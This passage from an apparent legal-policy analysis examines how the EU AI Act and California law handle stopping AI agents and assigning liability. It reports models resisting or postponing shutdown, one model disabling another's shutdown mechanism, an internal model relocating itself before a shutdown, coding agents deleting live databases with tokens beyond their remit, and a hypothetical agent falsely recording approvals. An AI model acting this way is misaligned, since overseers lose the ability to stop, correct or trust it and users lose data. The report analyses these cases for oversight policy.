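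| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The last column shows the opposite problem. An agent that obeys every shutdown request is easy to sabotage, because anyone who can send it text can switch it off. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger who had copied its owner's display name told it to. A stop procedure therefore needs a way to establish who is giving the order, which Article 14 does not mention.

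In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the system had confirmed from the signature that the order was genuine. Some models prioritized the task or kept going to finish work that was nearly complete. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

Kimi's reason has some basis, since stopping halfway through a change can leave software broken, and Article 14 calls for a safe state. But if the model can postpone the halt whenever it judges its work unfinished, it takes over a decision that the Act gives to the overseer. The provider should decide in advance what the system may finish after a stop command and how long it may take.

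These tests measured how models respond to a request they can ignore. They did not test whether a model could defeat a cut-off outside its control, and in the two benchmark sets the researchers did not run the models' commands. The rates also come from computing tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a recruitment agent would carry on after such a request.

Models may also resist the shutdown of other models. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a history of friendly interaction with. It did so even though the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. Google DeepMind researchers had found that self-preserving sabotage almost disappeared without such language, which businesses rarely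 use. If the Munich firm wanted one model to supervise another, it would need to check that the supervisor actually carried out a stop.

Outside experiments, OpenAI disclosed a milder case involving one of its internal models. While assisting a researcher, the model read in a Slack conversation that its instance would shut down for a system update. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself but dropped the idea, according to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report. Instead it saved notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to a new environment. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams did not consider this misalignment, but warned that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

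### Would a system with a resistant model fail Article 14?

A model's resistance to interruption affects compliance with the stop-button requirement mainly when the stop needs the model's cooperation. A model only produces output, and an ordinary program has to act on it. Perez points out that whoever controls that program can close an account or cut a connection whatever the model produces. The Munich firm's tool can stop sending CVs to the model, so it could comply with Article 14(4)(e) even if the model refused every shutdown request.

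Suppose the firm sells a version that also writes to applicants, books interviews and updates records through the supermarket chain's accounts. Its stop button sends the model a message, but in 1% of cases the model carries on. The recruiter cannot interrupt the system in those cases, which arguably breaches Article 14's requirement for a procedure that allows the system to halt. Recital 73 supports this reading because it refers to constraints that the system cannot override.

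The firm could reply that Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no maximum failure rate. It could also point out that mechanical stop buttons sometimes fail. This defence would be reasonable for a rare fault in a well-designed cut-off, but it is weak here because the firm could, at little cost, have made the button revoke the agent's access to the chain's accounts, so that the button no longer depended on the model's response.

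A stop button added at the end of development may not stop an agent that has enough access to interfere with the cut-off or start another copy of itself. For the button to work, the firm would also have to limit what the agent can change.

### The Munich firm or the San Francisco laboratory

The first argument for holding the Munich firm responsible is that the Act requires a system's provider to design it for oversight. The firm chose the model, wrote the surrounding program and decided which accounts the model could use. Although it might claim otherwise, the firm could also try shutdown requests on its own product without seeing inside the model, because Biyani and colleagues released their code and their method works on recordings of an agent's ordinary work.

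However, the firm could not learn from such a test why the model resisted or whether it would behave the same way outside a test. The laboratory is much better placed to find out because it can examine the model's training, internal activity and unrestricted versions. That is the main argument for treating resistance as a matter for the laboratory under Article 55. The Code of Practice's definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to shut a model down reliably, and a correction by the laboratory could help every company that uses the model.

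Article 55 also has gaps. It covers only models with systemic risk. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench 2, but its name indicates 27 billion parameters, so its training may have stayed below the 10^25 threshold. The laboratory could also argue that a model which sometimes finishes a programming task after a stop request is a nuisance and poses no systemic risk. And the laboratory may not know that the Munich firm has given the model access to personnel records.

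The better view is that each company answers for the part it controls. If the system kept running because its stop button only sent the model a request to stop, the Munich firm is at fault, even if the laboratory could have trained the model to follow such requests more reliably. If the model got past a well-protected cut-off, the AI Office should ask why the laboratory's evaluations had not revealed that ability. If the model were below the systemic-risk threshold, the laboratory would have no Article 55 duty, and the firm would have to compensate for the model's behaviour or choose another model.

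### California's abandoned shutdown duty

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability for the models themselves. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, and to some modified versions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the bill as it stood that June, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it began training, which meant stopping the training, the model, and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled.

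The developer also had to state in writing when it would use this capability. Operators of large computing clusters similarly had to be able to cut off customers who were training such models. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown. SB 1047 required the developer to be able to stop a model whatever its use, whereas Article 14 gives that ability to the people supervising a particular system.

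Developers of openly shared models worried about having to build a permanent kill switch into software that anyone could download. The committee replied that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, so downloaded copies "will not contain an immutable kill switch". This met the objection but left out the copies that would be hardest to stop.

Shutdown could also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Perez notes that the later text required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure. This was the "safe state" problem on a much larger scale, and the bill did not prescribe the order in which to shut things down.

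Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047 as a whole. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The AI Act's oversight rules start from that consideration.

SB 53 has no shutdown duty. A large developer could promise in its published framework to maintain a way of stopping its models, and the state could penalise it for breaking that promise. But Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provided for halting a model already running. SB 53 also gives the state no power to interrupt a model after a critical safety incident.

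In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, tried to revive the idea by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system was capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. Developers carrying out such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records so that investigators could examine what had happened. The bill had not become law when Perez published his survey in October.

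## A coding agent that no high-risk category covers

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds, so a stop button would have been little use. The accident involved a paying customer using a commercial product for everyday work, unlike the escapes that have happened during developers' own tests.

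### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before they go live. Its instructions were never to guess and not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code).

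When a login detail didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

Railway's own account matches the main points. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token had the broadest of four access levels and that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made it obvious which level to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately, and the backups seemed to disappear with them.

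The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. The loss was temporary because Railway kept separate disaster backups. Its chief executive said the team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway then added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to review how it presents token permissions.

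Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like a ranking tool's explanation of a score, this may not be the real reason. The instructions also had a gap, since the rule Crane quotes covers git commands and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. A human programmer would have understood the rule's purpose, but a company can't rely on an agent to do so.

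A better-known case from July 2025 is harder to reconstruct. An agent made by Replit, a programming platform, deleted a database during a "code and action freeze", wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, then got a message from the agent that he could not restore the data. That was wrong, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which adds that the application was a demonstration, although the data was real. Replit had used one database for previews, testing and live operation. In response, it began automatically separating development databases from live ones, its chief executive said in a statement quoted by The Stack.

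### Why the agent is not high-risk

Suppose the supermarket chain in Lyon has the same accident in September 2028, when all the EU's high-risk rules apply. Its developers use a coding agent to maintain the website where customers order groceries, and the agent deletes the order database.

The agent is an AI system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents have no separate legal category but are typically AI systems, because they contain a general-purpose model and have an interface. The chain is the deployer, and the agent's vendor is the provider. The company hosting the database has no duties under the Act for this agent because it neither supplied nor used it.

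The agent's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is writing, testing and maintaining software. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk only if it is a product covered by the listed safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent check before sale. An AI system that stops a lift from moving with its doors open might qualify, but those laws don't cover a grocery website. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

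Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text published for consultation in May. The nearest entry for a coding agent is critical infrastructure, but it covers only safety components, so it doesn't include an agent that writes code for a supermarket's website. An office agent that drafts emails and books meeting rooms also falls outside the list.

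Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do fall within Annex III. A provider can use the exemption if the system has at least one of four limited purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
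- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt, but not if it scores the applicants. A provider also can't split an agent into modules and exempt each one if together they influence a decision about a person in a high-risk use. Profiling always rules out the exemption, as it does for the Munich firm's ranking tool.

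Annex III does not cover the coding agent, so its vendor does not need the Article 6(3) exemption. A provider that relies on that exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The coding agent's vendor has to do neither, so regulators may have no record that the agent exists.

None of these steps depends on the agent's permissions. The Commission's draft says that human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so the Munich firm cannot take its CV-ranking tool off the list by adding a supervisor. By the same reasoning, the supermarket chain's coding agent stays off the list even if nobody supervises it. Articles 14 and 26 require no oversight of the agent, even if it can delete every database the chain owns.

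If those articles did apply, they would help only partly. No supervisor could have read and stopped the delete command in nine seconds. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) similarly argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, although agents may act faster than people can follow and take irreversible actions. A design measure, such as requiring a person to confirm each deletion, would have been more useful. But Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a lost order database is mainly a commercial loss.

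### The duties that remain

The AI literacy duty, as weakened by the Omnibus, still applies to the chain. For developers using a coding agent, it could mean training on which tokens the agent can find and what each one permits. But PocketOS was mistaken about Railway's permissions, which a general course on AI might not cover.

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. An office agent that answers customers' emails may have to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but this would not stop it from deleting their orders. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies to agents, but it does little to prevent accidental damage.

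If the model has systemic risk, its provider must assess and mitigate that risk, including loss of control. The Commission points to parts of the Code of Practice that require signatories to consider a model's autonomy and its use in agents. Anthropic could therefore be expected to test how often its most capable models take destructive actions that nobody requested. But Anthropic could not know that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and one deleted database is far smaller in scale than a risk that spreads across the EU market. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain how far providers must consider "foreseeable" uses of their models in agents, and how they can adequately mitigate loss of control for an agent.

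Other EU laws address the damage more directly. The law firm Steptoe lists data protection and cybersecurity rules among those that already apply to agents. Adam Leon Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts at least nine legal instruments that companies need to consider. Because the chain's order database contains customers' names and addresses, the General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident. That duty encourages good backups, whatever caused the data loss. It does not require anyone to supervise the agent, and it would not apply if the agent deleted only stock records. Contracts and liability law may determine who pays for the damage.

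### An agent built on a smaller model

Suppose the chain replaces its coding agent with one built on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 27 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

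6 × (27 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 operations

This is about half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about a twentieth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so SB 53 does not apply to the model. The developer has the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, but some of them do not apply if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence. None of these duties requires the developer to check whether people can control the model.

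The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, and under its guidance, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But a modest model that can maintain a website would probably not be capable enough to qualify.

The agent's purpose is still coding, so the high-risk rules don't apply either. Nobody has a specific duty under the AI Act to find out whether the agent ignores instructions, uses tokens meant for something else or keeps working after being asked to stop. The AI literacy duty normally still applies, but it concerns what the chain's staff understand and doesn't limit what the agent may do.

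This matters more because smaller models are not reliably easier to control. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters had the highest rate of non-compliance on command-line tasks. The PocketOS accident also depended more on access than on advanced ability. Any model that can use a terminal can send a one-line delete command, and a less capable model may be more likely to send it to the wrong place.

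### When the customer changes the purpose

A general-purpose agent can still become high-risk. Suppose the chain's personnel department sets up its office agent to rank 600 job applications. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The chain would then have the same duties that the Munich firm has for its ranking tool, including the design requirements in Article 14, and would also have a deployer's duties under Article 26.

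Under Article 25(2), the vendor would stop being the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate with the chain and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. It is unclear how much the chain must do to change the agent's purpose. A permanent recruitment workflow looks like a clear case, but a single prompt from one recruiter does not. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

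The vendor may have these duties from the start if it advertises the agent too broadly. The general part of the European Commission's draft says that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The results for the chain could be surprising:

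| How the vendor presents the agent | What the chain uses it for | High-risk? | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| For software development only | Maintaining its website | No | Nobody |
| For software development only | Ranking job applicants | Yes | The chain |
| For every department, including recruitment | Ranking job applicants | Yes | The vendor |
| For every department, including recruitment | Maintaining its website | Probably, under the draft | The vendor |

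The final row follows because the provider has to classify the system before selling it, and a system can be high-risk even if no customer ever uses it for a high-risk purpose. A literal reading would then require the chain to assign a competent person to oversee a general agent that maintains its website, but not a specialised coding agent with the same access to the same database. Vendors can largely avoid this result by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. The draft therefore encourages them to describe their agents more carefully, but not to restrict what the agents can delete.

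### Proposals for agent-specific rules

The Commission considers the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover AI agents". It calls its views preliminary and says the AI Office may develop strategies for agents if necessary. In April, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the rules covered agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported doubts about whether every agent meets the definition of an AI system.

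For coding agents, that doubt matters less than the content of the rules. The Commission is right that the Act covers them, but the Act imposes few duties on a system whose purpose is not on a high-risk list. Gardhouse and Oueslati also conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to address agents explicitly. According to WatersTechnology's *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo*, the Commission's request for those standards does not use the term "agent". Better standards would help the provider of a recruitment agent, but they would probably not have applied to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, one of Gardhouse and Oueslati's examples, which deleted a live environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage.

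The Commission cannot easily fill this gap itself. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III. When deciding whether to add one, it must consider how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily people can reverse the results. These criteria suit coding agents well. But the new use must also fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that posed by the uses already listed. A general category for agents with access to company systems would almost certainly need new legislation.

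Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose regulating what people delegate to agents. They recommend contracts with a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the operational risk of the task. For example, an agent might read error logs freely, need approval to change a live website and have no authority to delete a database. They also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

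Crane wants the systems connected to agents to require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and to limit tokens to particular operations and environments. He also argues that companies cannot rely on written instructions to the model, because "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Cursor's support staff described a similar limit in a forum reply about another deletion (*Critical incident*). Cursor's protection for files outside a project restricted the agent's editing tools but not its terminal commands.

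The main objection to a high-risk category based on autonomy or permissions is that it would be far too broad. Almost every useful coding agent can delete something, and so can an office agent that manages a calendar. Customers also change permissions often, so a vendor could not know at the time of sale whether its product was high-risk. A two-person software company might need a quality-management system and technical documentation before it could sell an agent that tidies old files. The Commission defends the limited list in Annex III as a way to avoid unnecessary burdens on most AI systems. A permissions test would also be hard to confine to AI, because conventional scripts can send the same delete command. Railway's interface treated the agent's request the same way it would have treated one from a script.

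This is a good argument against putting every agent with database access through the full high-risk procedure, but a much weaker one against a narrow duty for irreversible actions, such as a waiting period before a hosting company permanently deletes a customer's live data. Railway already had such a delay on its website and extended it to its programming interface within days of the accident, which suggests the change was manageable.

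Companies can adopt these safeguards without a law, and some do so after an accident. But Replit's changes in 2025 did not protect Railway's customers nine months later. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an alleged deletion by another coding agent. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and had reportedly wiped a finished season. A mandatory waiting period would protect a hosting company's customers regardless of the size of the agent's model or how the vendor described the agent's purpose. It would not protect files on a developer's own computer, where the agent's vendor would have to provide the safeguard.

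## Who answers when a business builds on another company's model

In 2028, the Munich firm replaces its ranking tool with a recruitment agent that runs on the San Francisco laboratory's model. The supermarket chain in Lyon lets the agent invite applicants to interviews by itself, but a recruiter must approve every rejection. One Friday night, the agent emails rejections to 550 of the 600 applicants. On Monday, the recruiter opens the agent's activity report and finds her approval recorded next to each rejection, although she never gave it.

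The coding agent at PocketOS fell outside every high-risk category. This agent is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants, so the firm and the chain both have oversight duties. The laboratory also has duties as the model's provider. Which company broke the law depends on why the agent sent the emails.

### Three possible causes

| Cause | Duty most clearly breached | Who had the information | Who could have prevented it |
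|---|---|---|---|
| The model tends to get round obstacles and then report that it followed the procedure | The laboratory's duty to inform the firm about the model's limitations (Article 53), if it knew of the tendency | The laboratory, from its tests | The laboratory, by retraining the model, or the firm, with stricter controls |
| The firm gave the agent full use of the chain's email account and relied on a written instruction to wait for approval | The firm's duty to design the agent for human oversight (Article 14) | The firm | The firm |
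| The chain kept using the agent after recruiters had reported unapproved emails | The chain's duty to suspend use and inform the firm and the authority (Article 26) | The chain, and the firm if anyone told it | The chain, or the firm if it could switch the agent off remotely |

If the model's tendency was the cause, whether the laboratory breached a duty depends on what it knew. Suppose its tests before release showed that in 2% of long office tasks the model used a permitted tool for a forbidden purpose and then recorded that it had followed the rules. In Lyon, the permitted tool was the channel meant for invitations, and the model used it to send the rejections. Article 55 is a poor fit because 550 wrongful emails are not a systemic risk, even though the Code of Practice lists deception as a source of loss of control. Article 53 fits better because the firm needed to know about the tendency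 to design its controls. But if the laboratory tested the model properly and did not find the tendency, it had nothing to pass on and may have breached no duty.

The firm would still have to answer for the agent, since a provider's duties cover the whole system, including the parts it buys. It could also have easily prevented most of the damage by using ordinary software to check that every email in the invitation channel was an invitation.

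The laboratory bears almost no responsibility for the excessive permissions, because it could not know which accounts the firm had connected. The false report is also partly the firm's fault. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the model's summary of its own work is a poor substitute for a log from the mail server.

If the chain ignored its recruiters' warnings, it breached Article 26, but the firm may also be at fault. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the firm learned of the problem in March but only sent the chain a warning and left the agent running on its own servers until June, it would not have met this duty.

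A real investigation would probably find more than one cause. The evidence would also be spread across three organizations: the laboratory has the test results, the firm has the prompts and permissions, and the chain has the complaints.

### What the laboratory must tell the firm

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that intend to build on them. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. The European Commission (2025) explains this need in its guidelines on these models. The minimum content, set out in Annex XII, includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the format and size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source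 models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

Annex XII does not mention tendencies such as false reporting. The general word "limitations" arguably covers them, because a firm cannot design an approval step properly without knowing that the model may evade it. Still, the laboratory could supply every listed item and argue it had complied. The test results that would help the firm most may be in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, not to customers.

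Article 25(4) could fill this gap from 2 December 2027. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Munich firm could ask for test results on unapproved actions, advance notice of model updates and a named engineer to call when something goes wrong.

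The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that Article 25(4) covers. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. The final Article 25 names models but contains no penalty of its own. It also does little about unequal bargaining power. A firm with a turnover of €8 million will usually have to accept the standard terms of a laboratory with $3 billion in revenue, although the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms that the firm could cite in negotiations.

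The firm may have no contract with the laboratory, since many companies rent models through a cloud platform. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a provider may then not know all its suppliers, and a supplier may not know that anyone is using its product for hiring. He proposes passing information along the existing contracts, from the laboratory to the cloud company and then to the firm. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4), and they could refuse requests for information the provider did not need to meet a specific obligation. The more an input affected the system's risks, the more the provider could ask for.

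These limits would spare suppliers many speculative requests, but they could leave the Munich firm with very little help. The cloud company can pass on only what the laboratory gives it, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) is "largely silent" on exchanges further up the chain. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. A laboratory could then prohibit use in recruitment, avoid asking what its customers were building and owe them no help. CERRE, the research centre that published the paper, discloses support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models.

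Trade secrets are a more legitimate reason for a laboratory to withhold information. It may not want customers to see its internal procedures or a list of unfixed security weaknesses. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party or a regulator could examine such material instead. Contracts could provide for a third party, but sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need further guidance, because Article 25(4) frames the duty as owed to the customer.

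### When one company takes over another's role

Under Article 25(1), the supermarket chain becomes the agent's provider if it changes the agent's purpose, puts its own name on it or makes a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's amended text defines this modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

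This could reverse the result when excessive permissions are the cause. Suppose the firm delivered the agent with a software lock on rejections, and the chain's IT department removed it to save time. The chain may then have become the provider, with all the design duties the firm would otherwise have had. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists new external tools and changes to human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance.

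The outcome is less clear if the chain only uses a setting the firm offers. Schnurr gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own menu. Who has to reassess the system may depend on whether the vendor covered that setting in its original assessment, so the vendor can influence where that duty later falls. He also describes a case that Article 25 handles badly, in which an agent with access to a whole organisation's systems starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. The article depends on a person having changed the system's purpose, and here nobody did.

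When the role does pass to another company, the original provider normally has to help. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. The Munich firm would like this help from the laboratory, but the list applies to whoever first supplied the AI *system*. A model supplier has only the more general duty in Article 25(4).

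A separate test determines whether the firm becomes the provider of a *model*. It is already the provider of the agent, whatever it does to the model inside. If it also became a model provider, it would take on duties under Article 53, and under Article 55 if the modified model had systemic risk. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the laboratory's model, the threshold would be:

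(2 × 10^26) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 operations

Training the model further on 50,000 past hiring decisions might take 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification.

If the firm does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. For the laboratory's model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, a twentieth of the threshold that would apply if the firm knew the compute. A laboratory that keeps its training compute secret therefore lowers the threshold at which its customers become model providers, though ordinary fine-tuning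 would still fall far below it.

The compute criterion does not measure changes in behaviour well. If the old hiring decisions taught the model to skip approvals, the firm would have caused the tendency with very little compute, and the laboratory would remain the model's provider. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could find a significant change below it. But a new tendency to skip approvals may not count as a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In this example, the gap does limited harm because the firm is responsible for the agent anyway.

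The laboratory can also avoid the role by expressly excluding the EU market, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes. If the Munich firm builds on such a model anyway and sells the product in the EU, it takes on the model duties too, although it has little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

### Compensation for a rejected applicant

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities. An applicant who wants compensation must rely on other law, and the EU's main reform in this area will probably not help her.

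The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Inside Privacy notes that it now covers software, including AI, and that victims can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer but is not liable for lost money. The Munich firm would therefore be liable if the agent caused an applicant a medically recognised psychological injury or corrupted her private files, but not merely because she lost the chance of a job. Under the directive's recitals, discrimination does not by itself trigger liability.

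Where the directive does apply, it makes the cause easier to find when several companies are involved. The laboratory can be liable alongside the firm, as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording. A manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update, as Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) explains. The chain is not a manufacturer, so the directive would not normally make it pay for ignoring warnings.

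Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith found that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other countries had drafts. Germany was among the most advanced, while France had not published a draft. On 4 December, Januschewsky wrote that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Directives do not normally bind private companies until countries write them into national law, so victims in a late country may have to rely on the old rules until then.

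The AI Liability Directive would have suited the applicant better. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what the AI did. The Commission proposed it in 2022, giving discrimination in recruitment as one example, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its simplification programme.

The 2026 incidents revived the dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced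 AI?*, noted that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen likewise considered the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. They may be right about prevention, but that does not help the applicant, because the Act contains no right to damages.

Her most promising claim is probably against the chain under data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and its recitals mention online recruitment without human intervention. It also provides compensation for financial and non-financial damage. If the agent's choices were discriminatory, national equality law may help as well. Under either law, the employer would be the obvious defendant even if the laboratory's model caused the harm, and the employer would then have to recover the money from its supplier.

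### California's rule on autonomy and the first lawsuits

A company might argue in court that it never told the agent to reject anyone and that the agent acted on its own. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has ruled out this defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If the same events happened in California, none of the three companies could use it. But the applicant would still have to prove the rest of her claim, and each company could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that one of the others was at fault. The section doesn't settle how the companies should divide liability among themselves.

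The first lawsuits over the 2026 incidents concern a developer acting alone. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI because its agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies on California's computer crime law and cites section 1714.46 to block the defence that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

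LASST faces two difficulties. The computer crime law covers people who *knowingly* gain access without permission, and removing the autonomy defence does not prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Hugging Face chose to negotiate, and in July it asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared.

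A similar problem arises under federal law. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can apply to a company whose AI broke into a system without human instruction. The question also concerns Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

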